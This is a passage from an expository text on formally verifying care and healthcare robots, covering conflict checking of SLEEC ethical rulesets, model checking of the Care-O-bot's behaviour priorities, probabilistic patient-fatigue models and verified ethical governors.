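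Even when the rules are compatible, the robot may have to behave oddly. If the alarm sounds one second after the fall, the shortened ban makes the robot wait 59 seconds before reporting a possible fire. Shortening the ban also weakens every refusal, even when there is no fire. After the minute, the revised rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so the robot could call for help 61 seconds after a lucid person refused it and still comply.

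One alternative is to add a defeater that lifts the ban when the smoke alarm is already sounding. This would fix the top row, but it would not help if the alarm started after the fall was detected, because the robot reads its measures only at that moment. Calinescu and colleagues separately describe a control on the running robot that lets the smoke-alarm rule override the ban, which would fix every row. This priority is not in the written rules, so checking the rules alone does not cover it.

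### The user who cannot answer

R3's other fault is that an unresponsive user, who cannot assent to a call, gets no help. R3 bans the call only for the first four minutes, but nothing requires the robot to call after that, so a robot that does only what its rules require will never call.

The revised rule, R3', combines the one-minute ban with a defeater that covers only responsive users, so the robot must call on behalf of an unresponsive user within four minutes.

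R3' still does not protect someone who refuses help and loses consciousness 30 seconds later. The robot read both measures when the user fell, so the ban runs for its full minute and no duty to call follows. A second *HumanOnFloor* event would make the robot read the measures again, but it might not issue one because the user is already on the floor. The designers could add a rule that makes loss of responsiveness a separate trigger, with a call due within four minutes, which would not conflict with the one-minute ban.

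A confused user is harder to protect, because anyone who answers "Are you okay?" counts as responsive, whether or not they understand what they are refusing. A measure called *hasCapacity* would be easy to add to the rule, but the robot would need a way to determine its value. Getir Yaman and colleagues note that a robot may have to infer some measures, for example by estimating distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. An estimate of someone's capacity to refuse treatment would probably be at least as uncertain, and a mistake could lead the robot to override a competent person's refusal or leave an incompetent person without help.

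### Checking rules in pairs and all together

A careful reader could find the faults in the three-rule ALMI example by hand, but the full ALMI ruleset has 39 rules. Researchers use two methods to check rulesets of this size automatically.

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into *tock-CSP*, a process algebra, which is a mathematical notation for programs that interact through events. A special event called *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time. If a tock is one minute, R2 becomes, in slightly simplified form,

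*SmokeDetectorAlarm* → (2 ◀ (*CallEmergencySupport* → *Skip*)).

The arrow means "and then", *Skip* means that the rule is satisfied, and 2 ◀ allows at most two tocks before the call. The ban in R3 becomes *Wait*(4), which lets four tocks pass without permitting a call. If the two processes run side by side and both start at minute 0, they get stuck after two tocks, because R2 does not allow a third tock before the call and R3 does not yet allow the call. The model checker FDR searches the combined behaviour of two rules for such conflicts.

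The researchers chose tock-CSP because they can use the same notation later to check a design of the robot against the rules. However, the tock-CSP check compares rules only two at a time, so it misses faults that involve three. For example, a robot that helps people dress might have three rules about curtains. The first requires it to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. The second requires it to signal immediately after such a request, with the same exception, and the third requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of signalling. The second and third rules together make the first unnecessary, but neither does so alone.

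This example comes from *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* by Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024). Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the whole ruleset at once. It translates the rules into first-order logic and uses a solver to check whether any sequence of events satisfies a given formula. *L*(*Rules*) denotes the set of all sequences that obey every rule. The tool checks for four kinds of fault.

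- A rule is in *conflict* if triggering it can make a violation unavoidable. In a *vacuous* conflict, this happens whenever the rule is triggered, so no sequence in *L*(*Rules*) triggers it. In a *situational* conflict, it happens only after certain histories, none of which has yet broken a rule.
- A rule is *redundant* if removing it permits nothing new. The solver looks for a sequence that obeys all the other rules and breaks this one, and finds none.
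- A ruleset is *insufficient* if the robot can obey every rule and still do something the stakeholders want to prevent. For a concern *c*, this means that *L*(*Rules*) ∩ *L*(*c*) is not empty.
- A ruleset is *over-restrictive* if it rules out something the robot is supposed to do. For a purpose *p*, this means that *L*(*Rules*) ∩ *L*(*p*) is empty.

For example, suppose a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. It must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the stakeholders want it to stay for at least half an hour, the rules are over-restrictive.

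The checks for conflict and redundancy use only the rules. The other two checks compare the rules with the concerns and purposes that people have written down, so they partly validate the rules. LEGOS-SLEEC would find the gap for the user who refuses and then loses consciousness only if the stakeholders had listed that case as a concern and given the robot an event to represent it.

The methods also differ in what they count as a conflict. Calinescu and colleagues describe the pairwise method as finding two rules that no possible robot could always both obey. R2 and R3' do not conflict by that definition, because a robot that calls immediately after every alarm can always obey both. Feng and colleagues would count the leftover case as a situational conflict, since a robot that waits 90 seconds has not yet broken any rule when the fall makes it impossible to obey both. Their definition is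 more useful to an engineer whose robot may be slow to respond.

Situational conflicts are hard to find because the solver must find a history after which every continuation breaks a rule. Feng and colleagues simplify the search by looking for moments when a rule is triggered but its response is already blocked, for example by a ban that covers the whole period in which the robot must act. Every conflict this search finds is real, but it misses conflicts in which no single response is blocked, so finding none does not prove that the rules never conflict.

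### What nine case studies found

Feng and colleagues tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, among them a forest-protection drone, a factory robot and two systems for cars. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small teams. Each team reviewed its rules by hand and agreed on them before the tool checked them. The participants then judged whether each fault the tool reported was real.

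The results by case study add up to 68 genuine faults: 38 insufficiencies, 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies and 2 cases of over-restrictiveness. The paper's abstract gives 62, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a later description of the tool, gives 40 for the same number of rules. All three totals support the main finding that many faults survived an expert review. Four of the systems involved health or care.

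| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Insufficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, home assistance | 39 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Body sensor network, detects health emergencies | 29 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DressAssist, helps people dress | 31 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DAISY, triage in an emergency department | 26 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The tool checked each ruleset in less than a minute. It found no vacuous conflicts in the nine rulesets, probably because a rule that can never be obeyed is easy to spot by hand. The situational conflicts were much harder to spot. Each involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures had particular values.

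The participants rejected six reported insufficiencies as spurious and attributed them to concerns worded too generally. Some of these judgements took long discussion. In one case, they had to decide whether it was bad that patients could disconnect the sensors monitoring their health. The solver can show that the rules permit this, but people have to decide whether it is a failure of care or a patient's right.

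About 60 per cent of the repairs added a rule, 23 per cent refined one, 10 per cent deleted one and 7 per cent merged rules. New rules can create new conflicts, so a team has to rerun the checks after each round of repairs. The participants asked for the tool to suggest repairs and said they would have preferred to use it while writing the rules. They estimated that skipping the manual review would have saved at least ten hours.

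The study had no control group and did not measure how many faults the tool missed. The people who wrote the rules were also co-authors of the paper, although the researchers kept them separate from those who built the tool. None of the eight participants took part as a patient, care-home resident or carer, so the study shows that professionals can find faults in their own rules, but not whether the people under the robot's care would accept those rules.

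The tool's explanations originally listed every measure at every moment. Kolyakov and colleagues later cut the measures irrelevant to the fault from these explanations. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer each resolved faults faster with the new version. But each person used the two versions on different case studies, and the new version also autocompleted rules, so it is hard to tell how much the new explanations helped.

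### Whether a ruleset can be complete

A ruleset can pass every check and still omit a situation that nobody considered. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes complete requirements as a prerequisite for verification, but adds that it is very hard to write requirements that capture what is obviously reasonable to a person in a given situation. Calinescu and colleagues raise this objection to their own method, citing Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that no set of rules could describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance.

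They do not claim to have refuted him. They propose that developers search systematically for defeaters, that stakeholders adopt formal criteria for when to stop, and that engineers keep the rules separate from the rest of the program so they can revise them after deployment. If the participants cannot reach a stable ruleset, developers should not build the robot. The stopping criteria still need research.

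De Sanctis and colleagues stop when no new concerns arise, which shows only that the participants have run out of ideas. The teams in the nine case studies had also finished and agreed on their rules, but the tool found genuine insufficiencies in every case. It found only the gaps that involved a concern someone had thought to write down.

A missing rule matters more in a SLEEC ruleset than it does for the aircraft agent Ethan, which still compares plans by its ethical policy after its prepared ones run out. A SLEEC rule applies only once its trigger occurs, so in an unforeseen situation a robot can do anything and still comply. De Sanctis and colleagues define the ethically acceptable states as those in which no rule is triggered, assuming the ruleset is complete. They acknowledge that an incomplete ruleset can let the robot reach unacceptable states, and no rule would then trigger a correction.

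The objection therefore refutes any claim that a robot's rules cover everything that might happen in a home or hospital, but not the narrower claim that a robot that obeys the rules cannot cause any harm on a written list. LEGOS-SLEEC can prove this narrower claim for each harm that the stakeholders can express in terms of the robot's events and measures.

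## Verifying a care robot's controller in a home or hospital

A consistent ruleset protects people only if the robot's controller follows it. Researchers were checking the controllers of home robots years before Townsend and others published the procedure for writing SLEEC rules in 2022. One group studied the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, a tray and a synthesised voice. The research institute Fraunhofer IPA designed it as a kind of butler. The University of Hertfordshire ran one in its Robot House, a three-bedroom suburban house near Hatfield. The house has more than 50 sensors, which detect things like an open fridge door or a person on the sofa.

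### Turning the robot's rules into a model

The Care-O-bot decides what to do by consulting a database of 31 default rules. Each rule lists conditions and actions. For example, if the tray is up and empty, the robot turns its light yellow, lowers the tray, turns the light white and records that the tray is down.

In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) translated these rules into Brahms, a language that NASA has used to model teams of astronauts and robots. Brahms has a similar "when this holds, do that" construct, so most rules needed only one equivalent. A second program then converted the Brahms model into Promela, the input language of SPIN, the model checker that had earlier checked the unmanned aircraft.

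The model also includes a house and a resident, and it covers one afternoon, from noon to six. At any point the resident may go to the kitchen, go to the living room, watch television, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. Medicine is due at five o'clock, and the doorbell never rings.

SPIN confirmed four properties. Two of them state that if the resident sends the robot to the kitchen or to the sofa, it eventually goes there. With B for "the robot believes", the kitchen property is, in slightly simplified form,

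G(B *sent to kitchen* → F B *in kitchen*).

Another property states that if someone is on the sofa and the television is on, the robot eventually comes to the sofa and asks whether they would like to watch together. The last one concerns the medicine:

G(*5 pm* → F B *medicine due*).

SPIN explored 746,497 states for the television property and 652,573 for each of the others. Each check took between 20 and 31 seconds and used 10 to 12 gigabytes of memory on a laptop with 16, which left little memory for a more detailed model.

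Webster and colleagues derived the medicine property from the requirement that the robot remind the resident at the correct time. But a robot that comes to believe the medicine is due and then says nothing would still satisfy their formula. The aircraft researchers also checked a formula that was weaker than their rules on avoiding collisions, but in their system a separate route planner carried out the manoeuvre. The care robot's reminder is one of its own high-level behaviours, so a stronger formula could have included it.

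### Letting the doorbell ring

The robot in the real Robot House can carry out only one behaviour at a time, so each behaviour has a fixed priority from 0 to 90. When the conditions for several behaviours hold at once, the robot runs the one with the highest priority. Some behaviours always run to completion, while others stop as soon as the conditions for a higher-priority behaviour hold. The Brahms model left out both priorities and interruptions.

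Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open*, added them. They translated the rules by hand for another model checker, NuSMV, and removed the resident from the model. They let the sensors change at any moment in any combination. For example, the doorbell can ring while the fridge is open and the television is on. They checked seven properties.

| Property | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
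| If the fridge door is open and the robot has not told the user, it eventually goes to the living room and then says so | Fails | 11.1 |
| The same, once the robot has selected the fridge alert | Holds | 12.3 |
| If the user sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | Fails | 7.7 |
| The same, provided the robot at some point selects the trip | Fails | 9.3 |
| If someone is on the sofa with the television on, and the robot has not had the goal of watching television for an hour, it eventually comes over and suggests watching together | Fails | 11.6 |
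| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually goes up and the robot then records this | Holds | 6.4 |
| If the fridge alert becomes due during a trip to the kitchen, the robot breaks off the trip at the next step | Holds | 6.9 |

The two fridge properties at the top differ by a single condition. The one that fails is

G((*fridge open* ∧ ¬*user told*) → F(*in living room* ∧ F *says fridge open*)).

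Answering the doorbell has priority 70 and the fridge alert has priority 60, so the robot may go to the door instead of giving the alert. Adding *alert selected* to the left-hand side makes the property hold, because nothing can interrupt the alert once it starts. Trips to the kitchen have priority 40 and can be interrupted, so the robot may not arrive even after selecting one.

The property about breaking off a trip uses another temporal operator, X, which means "in the next state":

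G((*going to kitchen* ∧ ¬*moving tray* ∧ *fridge open* ∧ ¬*user told*) → X ¬*going to kitchen*).

The exception for the tray is there because the robot may not stop halfway through raising or lowering it.

The model had 130,593 reachable states, about a fifth of the number in the Brahms version, although its surroundings were much less predictable. Dixon and colleagues attribute the reduction to the direct translation, which avoided parts of Brahms that the robot's rules do not need, and to the removal of short delays. They dropped timing constraints of 60 seconds or less and counted the hour before the television offer in 15-minute steps. The model is therefore too coarse to check a rule such as "call for help within four minutes".

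All seven results matched the researchers' expectations, so the study revealed no fault they had missed. It did show how much the earlier proofs had depended on the quiet afternoon scenario. Dixon and colleagues could not prove any of the four properties that SPIN had confirmed, because a higher-priority behaviour might run first or interrupt.

Translating rules by hand is slow, and a mistake can make the model differ from the robot, so that a proof about the model may not hold for the robot. *CRutoN* (Gainer, Dixon and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that automatically translates sets of the robot's control rules into NuSMV input. An engineer who changes a rule can then generate a new model instead of editing the old one.

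### Which of these properties are ethical

The tray property is purely functional, since it concerns whether the robot correctly records the position of its own tray. Most of the others have some connection with the resident's interests. A robot that goes where the resident sends it leaves her in control, and Webster and colleagues describe the television offer as a way to maintain her social life. The medicine property comes closest to a duty of care.

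None of these properties describes a conflict between values. For example, they do not cover a resident who does not want company in front of the television, or one who hears the reminder and refuses the medicine. The researchers presented the work as a contribution to safety and trustworthiness, and did not claim to have verified the robot's ethics.

The designers made their main ethical choices when they set the priorities. The medicine reminder has priority 50 and is interruptible, which puts it below the doorbell and the fridge alert. By these settings, a visitor who rings at five o'clock stops the reminder. One could write this as a property too:

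G((*reminding about medicine* ∧ *doorbell needs answering*) → X ¬*reminding about medicine*).

Given the priorities, the formula should hold, but whether that is desirable depends on the medicine. A short delay hardly matters for many tablets but could matter for insulin, and a carer would have to decide which applies. In Moor's terms, the Care-O-bot is an implicit ethical agent, whose designers settled this question by choosing the number 50.

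### How the resident behaves

People are the hardest part of the environment to model. Before the Robot House studies, Stocker and others used Brahms to model a home-care scenario with a person, a human carer, a robot and a house, but the model was not based on a working robot's code. Webster and colleagues also modelled the person but took the robot's rules from the real system, and Dixon and colleagues modelled those rules without the person.

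Modelling the resident as someone who chooses from a short list of actions makes it possible to prove useful properties of the robot's controller. But the proof does not apply when something happens that the model leaves out, such as the resident falling asleep in front of the television or a neighbour calling.

Allowing the sensor readings in the model to take any value avoids this problem. If a property holds for every possible sequence of readings, it holds however the resident behaves, provided the model represents the robot and its sensors correctly. This works well for properties of the form "the robot never does this", but poorly for properties that say the robot will help, because the check also covers sequences that no household would produce.

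The fridge property shows the difficulty. In one run that violates it, somebody closes the fridge while the robot is answering the door, so the robot gives no alert and none is needed. In another, the fridge stays open but the doorbell rings every time the robot becomes free, so it never gives the alert. The first run is a violation only because the property is badly worded, and it should require an alert only if the door stays open. A milder form of the second could matter, since a busy household might delay an alert for a long time.

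An engineer can exclude endless ringing by proving the property only for runs in which the bell eventually stops. The result then depends on that assumption, and somebody has to check that it is true of the house. Dixon and colleagues did not make this assumption.

Researchers can also assign probabilities to what people do. They can then estimate how often the robot succeeds, which is more informative than reporting a failure because of one implausible sequence of events. The estimate's accuracy depends on those probabilities, and good data may not exist for people who are ill or confused.

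### A patient who tires and stops

Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, took the probabilistic approach to a robot that guides a patient along a hospital corridor to a doctor's office. Their model, from the Politecnico di Milano, includes the robot's acceleration and battery, and the patient's fatigue. Fatigue *F* runs from 0, fully rested, to 1, exhausted. If it stands at *F*₀ when a spell of walking or resting begins, then after *t* seconds it is

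*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)e^(−λ*t*) while walking,

*F*(*t*) = *F*₀e^(−μ*t*) while resting.

A large λ means the patient tires quickly, and a small μ means they recover slowly. The controller stops the walk when fatigue passes 0.9 and resumes it when fatigue falls to 0.3.

When the controller signals the patient to start or stop, the patient obeys only with a certain probability. The patient may also start or stop unprompted. At regular intervals the model draws a random number between 0 and a maximum *M*, and the patient acts on their own if it exceeds a threshold *T*, which happens with probability 1 − *T*/*M*. Lestingi and colleagues call this component "free will".

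Such a model is too complex to explore fully, so the study used *statistical model checking* with the tool Uppaal, which runs many random simulations and estimates the probability of a property from the share of runs in which it holds. The study estimated, for each of three patients, the chance of reaching the office within a time limit.

| Patient | Speed (cm/s) | λ | μ | Limit (s) | Estimated chance |
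|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 18 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 300 | 0.72 to 0.82 |
| Elderly, healthy | 8 | 0.008 | 0.0035 | 300 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Severe respiratory disease | 5 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 1,000 | below 0.10 |

The equations show why the patient with respiratory disease almost never arrives in time. Starting from rest, the patient reaches a fatigue of 0.9 after ln 10/0.025 ≈ 92 seconds of walking. If the floor plan uses centimetres, as the speeds do, the office is about 11 metres away in a straight line and takes 224 seconds to reach, so the patient has to rest on the way. Recovering from 0.9 to 0.3 takes ln 3/0.001 ≈ 1,099 seconds, which alone exceeds the limit. A designer who saw this could choose a nearer room or send a wheelchair.

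Oddly, the young patient does no better than the elderly one. The two ranges overlap slightly, so the difference may be due to chance, and the paper does not discuss it. A failure does not necessarily mean harm, because taking 301 seconds to arrive also counts as a failure.

The fatigue limit is the ethical constraint in this system, since it puts the patient's condition ahead of finishing the task. Lestingi and colleagues built this limit into the controller but estimated only the chance of completing the task. They could have tested the limit directly by using the same model to estimate how far a patient's fatigue rises above 0.9 before the controller reacts.

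Sampling also cannot prove that something never happens. Suppose a controller leads a patient into exhaustion in one run in 10,000. A sample of 500 runs would miss the problem about 95 per cent of the time. To check for a rare but serious harm, designers need either a very large sample or an exhaustive check of a simpler model.

The model of the patient's random choices is also limited. It gives a calm patient and a frightened one the same chance of stopping. The patient can choose when to walk but not where, so the model cannot represent a person with dementia who turns back towards the ward. Lestingi and colleagues planned to link the chance of an independent decision to the surroundings, and left deployment on a real robot to future work. Their percentages are therefore model predictions, unsupported by measurements of real patients.

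A system that leaves the decision to a person avoids part of this problem. DAISY, the emergency-department system whose rules Feng and colleagues checked, applies rules specified by clinicians to vital signs, symptoms and other details about the patient. It suggests possible diagnoses, investigations and treatments, and a clinician decides. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes DAISY as a proof of concept and lists evaluation with real patients and regulatory acceptance among the remaining work.

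### Checking a design against SLEEC rules

The Care-O-bot researchers built a model from a robot's existing rules, but engineers can also start with the model. In the method Calinescu and colleagues describe, engineers draw the controller's design in *RoboChart*, a diagram language for robot software. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the notation Getir Yaman and colleagues use for SLEEC rules, so a model checker can check the design against the rules. If the design passes, other tools can generate code from it, so a programmer does not have to reproduce the verified behaviour by hand.

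Getir Yaman and colleagues defined a form of conformance that treats measures differently from other events, because an ordinary comparison between two such processes cannot separate what the robot does from how it learns about its surroundings. For example, a rule may apply when the room is above a certain temperature, whether the robot has its own thermometer or gets the reading from the house. The robot must respond correctly to the facts that a rule mentions, but its designers may choose how it learns them.

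The checker returns a run for the faulty design of the home-assistance robot ALMI, which prioritised fetching ingredients over responding to an emergency. Each tock in the run stands for one minute, and R3 allows four minutes between the fall and the call.

| Events, in order | Tocks since the fall |
|---|---|
| *MealTime*, *userOccupied* false, *InformUser*, tock, *FetchingIngredients* | |
| *HumanOnFloor* | 0 |
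| tock, tock, tock, *AbandonFetchingIngredients* | 3 |
| tock, tock, *humanAssents* true, *CallEmergencySupport* | 5 |

The robot passes the four-minute limit before it has the user's answer. R3 would not have required a call if she had refused, so the missed deadline is a violation only because she says yes. The design also breaks the convention that the robot reads its measures immediately after the trigger, because the robot gets her answer five minutes late.

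If the robot takes *a* minutes to abandon its task and *c* minutes to obtain an answer, it complies when *a* + *c* ≤ 4. In this run, *a* is 3 and *c* is 2, so the robot exceeds the limit by one minute. Cutting *a* to two minutes would make this run comply, but would leave no spare time for a user who takes longer to reply. A design that abandons the ingredients as soon as it detects a fall has the full four minutes for the conversation.

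Counting time in whole minutes can let the robot exceed a four-minute limit by almost a minute. If the user falls just after one tock and the robot calls just before the fifth tock that follows, only four tocks have passed, so the design satisfies the rule even though almost five minutes have gone by. Using ten-second tocks and a limit of 24 reduces the maximum delay to just under four minutes and ten seconds, but gives the checker more steps to explore. Someone who approves a four-minute limit therefore needs to know which unit the engineers used.

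ALMI remains a prototype on a commercial robot, the TIAGo, and its demonstration used a simulated fall. Calinescu and colleagues illustrated the check on a candidate design, so it is not evidence of how quickly the robot would get help for a real person.

### When users teach the robot new behaviours

A resident's needs may change after the engineers finish their proof. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists changing homes and the variety of people with a stake in the robot as open problems for the Care-O-bot. In *Teach Me–Show Me*, Saunders, Syrdal and colleagues (2016) proposed letting older people, their carers or their relatives teach the robot new behaviours themselves. Each new behaviour changes the program, so an earlier proof may no longer apply.

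Suppose the robot has a behaviour with priority 50 that reminds a resident about her medicine if it is five o'clock and she has not yet had a reminder. A technician adds a behaviour with priority 60 that announces the news at five o'clock. Whenever the conditions for the reminder hold, so does the condition for the news, so the robot will announce the news every time and the resident will never hear the reminder.

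Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, built a check for such cases into the Care-O-bot's teaching system. Let *P*(*b*) be the set of conditions for behaviour *b*, and π(*b*) its priority. Behaviour *b*₁ *overrides* *b*₂ if

*P*(*b*₁) ⊆ *P*(*b*₂) and π(*b*₁) > π(*b*₂).

In one example, the robot already goes to the kitchen if the fridge door is open, with priority 30. The user then teaches it to go to the sofa and mention the fridge if the door is open and someone is sitting on the sofa, with priority 10. The new behaviour never runs, because the old one has higher priority and its condition is met whenever both of the new one's conditions are.

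If the priorities are equal, *b*₁ *interferes* with *b*₂, and either may run. This case matters most for non-technical users because, to keep teaching simple, the system does not let them set priorities and gives every new behaviour the same priority. When two of these behaviours compete, the robot runs whichever the database happens to return first.

The check compares lists of conditions and does not explore runs, so it can warn the user during the teaching session. Koay and colleagues note that engineers could instead generate a new model automatically after each addition and run a model checker on it. They decided against this because counterexamples would be too hard to explain to users.

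The researchers tested the system in the Robot House with 20 people aged 26 to 69. Each participant followed instructions to teach the robot behaviours, some of which caused interference. The system reported the problem and suggested how to resolve it, and the warnings helped participants understand it. The researchers found no significant effect of technical background, but with only 20 people they could easily have missed a moderate one. The participants also had a set task in a house where nobody lives, which is easier than working out what a relative with dementia needs and teaching it to a robot.

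The check concerns only whether each behaviour will get its turn to run. A carer could teach the robot to read out the day's medicines whenever someone comes into the living room, and if this blocked no other behaviour, the system would have no interference to report. Preventing the robot from announcing a resident's prescriptions to her visitors takes a property about privacy, such as

G(*visitor present* → ¬*mentions medicine*),

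and a fresh run of the model checker before the new behaviour goes live. The robot would also need some way to tell a visitor from the resident.

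## Verifying robots that make ethical choices while they run

With both the Care-O-bot's fixed priorities and SLEEC rules, designers have to say beforehand what the robot should do, but sometimes they can say only what matters most. Suppose a resident with poor eyesight is walking towards an open stairwell. The designers can decide beforehand that her safety comes before the robot's task. But whether and when the robot should move into her path depends on where they both are and how fast they are moving, so the robot has to compare its options at that moment.

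Blocking forbidden actions would not help her, because a robot that keeps dusting does nothing forbidden. Arkin's governor for military drones could only block actions, but his laboratory later built one for healthcare that intervenes. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher describe how it monitors conversations between a caregiver and a patient with Parkinson's disease. Patients often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss the usual non-verbal cues and care can suffer. When the governor detects a sign of trouble, such as a raised voice, it speaks or gestures.

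### Simulating the outcome of each action

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a governor called a *consequence engine*. It simulates every action open to the robot, along with how people nearby will move, and scores the outcome for each person and for the robot. Being safe scores 0, a collision scores 4 and falling into a hole scores 10. If all the actions leave the people equally safe, the engine allows any safe action. Otherwise it allows only the actions least harmful to people, even if the robot has to bump into someone.

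They tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small robots, and used other e-pucks to stand in for people. When one "person" headed for a hole, the robot always diverted it. When two did, the robot saved at least one of them in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the engine so that they could check it with AJPF, the model checker used for the unmanned aircraft. Winfield's robots had added up weighted scores for safety and for progress towards the goal, so progress could in principle outweigh harm to a person unless the designers chose the weights well. The new version first keeps only the actions with the lowest total harm to people, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest harm to the robot. From the remaining actions, the robot chooses the one that brings it closest to its goal.

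The researchers placed this engine in a world of 5 × 5 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two people had a 50 per cent chance of stepping towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that nobody falls in, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person. The researchers therefore added a condition about the path:

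G((B *person in danger* ∧ B *safe path to person*) → G ¬B *person in hole*).

This property holds for both people. But when the researchers exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities, they found that one of the two falls into the hole about 72 per cent of the time. The robot always moves first to a far corner, where the hole blocks its path to that person. The property is still true in those runs because there is no safe path. Someone who read only the proof could easily overestimate how well the robot protects people.

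Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any, all or none of four outcomes: a person falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, a person collides with something, or the robot collides with something. That gives 2⁴ = 16 sets of outcomes for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for all four. In every combination, the engine selected an action that would put a person in the hole only if all the other actions would too. Similar properties held for the other three outcomes.

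This check establishes the order of priorities, but not that the scores are sensible when several people are at risk. With Winfield's scores, three collisions total 12 and one fall scores 10, so the engine would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three. The check could not expose this because each action had at most one outcome of each kind. Dennis and colleagues also note that the engine looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless step that leaves only harmful options. It also evaluates an outcome the same way in every context, which they consider too simple for homes, where privacy can conflict with a duty to report.

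### A governor that proposes its own actions

The engine on the e-pucks needed the robot's controller to suggest every possible move, which is practical only in a very simple setting. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, described a governor that adds suggestions of its own. About once a second, it goes through these steps:

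1. The controller suggests tasks, such as walking to a particular object, and a simulator predicts where each would leave the robot and the person.
2. If the person would come too close to a danger whichever task the robot chose, a planner adds three more. One is to walk to the earliest point on the person's path that the robot can reach in time, and the others are to walk to points further along.
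3. The simulator runs these tasks as well, and a BDI program chooses the best task.
4. A recorder, which the researchers call an ethical black box, stores the program's beliefs and comparisons so that people can later reconstruct the decision.

The program ranks tasks by Asimov's three laws of robotics, which the researchers chose as a simple, familiar example and do not recommend for real robots. It first compares how far from danger each task would keep the person. If two tasks tie, it compares how well they obey any order the person has given, and then how far from danger they keep the robot. If the tasks are still tied and the person is close to danger, the program picks the one with the shorter walk, because the robot might fall over. If the person is not close to danger, it picks the one that lets the robot arrive early and wait.

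The program treats all distances beyond a threshold θ as equally good, so that tiny differences don't determine its choice. In effect it compares min(*d*, θ), where *d* is the distance from danger. If θ is 1.5 metres, a task that leaves the person 2 metres from the danger ties with one that leaves her 3 metres away, but 1.2 metres is better than 0.8. Setting these thresholds is an ethical choice as well as an engineering one. For example, a robot with a high threshold for its own safety will protect itself more readily.

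### Checking every ranking of two or three tasks

The model checker does not need the distances, because for any two tasks and any one law, either the first task is better, the second is better, or they tie. With three laws there are 3³ = 27 patterns, and AJPF explored them all, together with the possible results of the tie-breaks.

Let *t* ≺₁ *u* mean that task *t* is better than task *u* under the first law, and define ≺₂ and ≺₃ in the same way for the second and third laws. Bremner and colleagues checked one property for each law. Two of their printed formulas do not match their explanation, so the versions below follow the explanation.

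- G(B *chosen*(*t*) → ¬(*u* ≺₁ *t*))
- G((B *chosen*(*t*) ∧ *u* ≺₂ *t*) → *t* ≺₁ *u*)
- G((B *chosen*(*t*) ∧ *u* ≺₃ *t*) → (*t* ≺₁ *u* ∨ *t* ≺₂ *u*))

Under these properties, the robot never chooses a task *t* if the alternative *u* is better for the person. It chooses the less obedient task only to keep the person safer, and the task more dangerous to itself only to keep the person safer or to be more obedient. Together, the properties rule out every case in which the robot chooses *t* although *u* is better under the three laws. The four properties that researchers checked for the aircraft agent Ethan did not rule out every wrong choice. The properties here do not cover tie-breaks.

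All three held for two tasks. Each check explored 1,192 states and took less than a minute. Checking three tasks was much harder, because they form three pairs and the number of patterns rises to 3⁹ = 19,683. The researchers stopped that check after a week.

Many of those patterns are impossible. For example, *t* cannot keep the person further from danger than *u* while *u* keeps them further than *v* and *v* keeps them further than *t*. The researchers therefore told the checker to assume that if *t* is better than *u* and *u* is better than *v*, then *t* is better than *v*. This reduces the 27 patterns for each law to 19, and the total to 19³ = 6,859. They made a similar assumption about the overall ranking. The three checks then succeeded. Each explored 1,708,076 states and took between 64 and 76 hours.

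The property that the program always chooses some task also depends on these assumptions. Without them, AJPF quickly found a circular ranking, in which no task is best and the program chooses nothing. The assumptions seem safe for this robot because it compares ordinary numbers, such as min(*d*, θ), which cannot produce a circular ranking. Bremner and colleagues also give informal proofs. For other systems, they suggest a monitor that reports when the assumptions fail during operation.

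The proof may not hold for the real robot, for two reasons. First, the check covered three tasks, but the program compared five in the trials. Bremner and colleagues say three are enough because the planner adds three, but they also describe the program adding those three to the controller's suggestions. The result probably extends to five, because the program looks for a task that beats each of the others one-to-one, but the checker did not show this. Second, AJPF checked a model that a tool had translated from the robot's Python code, and a fault in the translation could make the proof wrong for the real program. The researchers recommend building a checker that works directly on the Python code.

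### What happened when the robots ran

Bremner and colleagues tested the governor on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, with a second NAO playing the person. The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and contained a dangerous object and a safe one.

| "Person" | Robot's goal | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | Dangerous object, on its own initiative | Went to the safe object |
| Stands still | Dangerous object, on the person's orders | Went to the dangerous object |
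| Walks to the dangerous object | Safe object | Stopped the person, then went to the safe object |
| Walks to the dangerous object | Dangerous object, on the person's orders | Stopped the person, then went to the dangerous object |
| Walks to the dangerous object, tie-breaks on | Safe object | Stopped the person closer to the danger, then went to the safe object |

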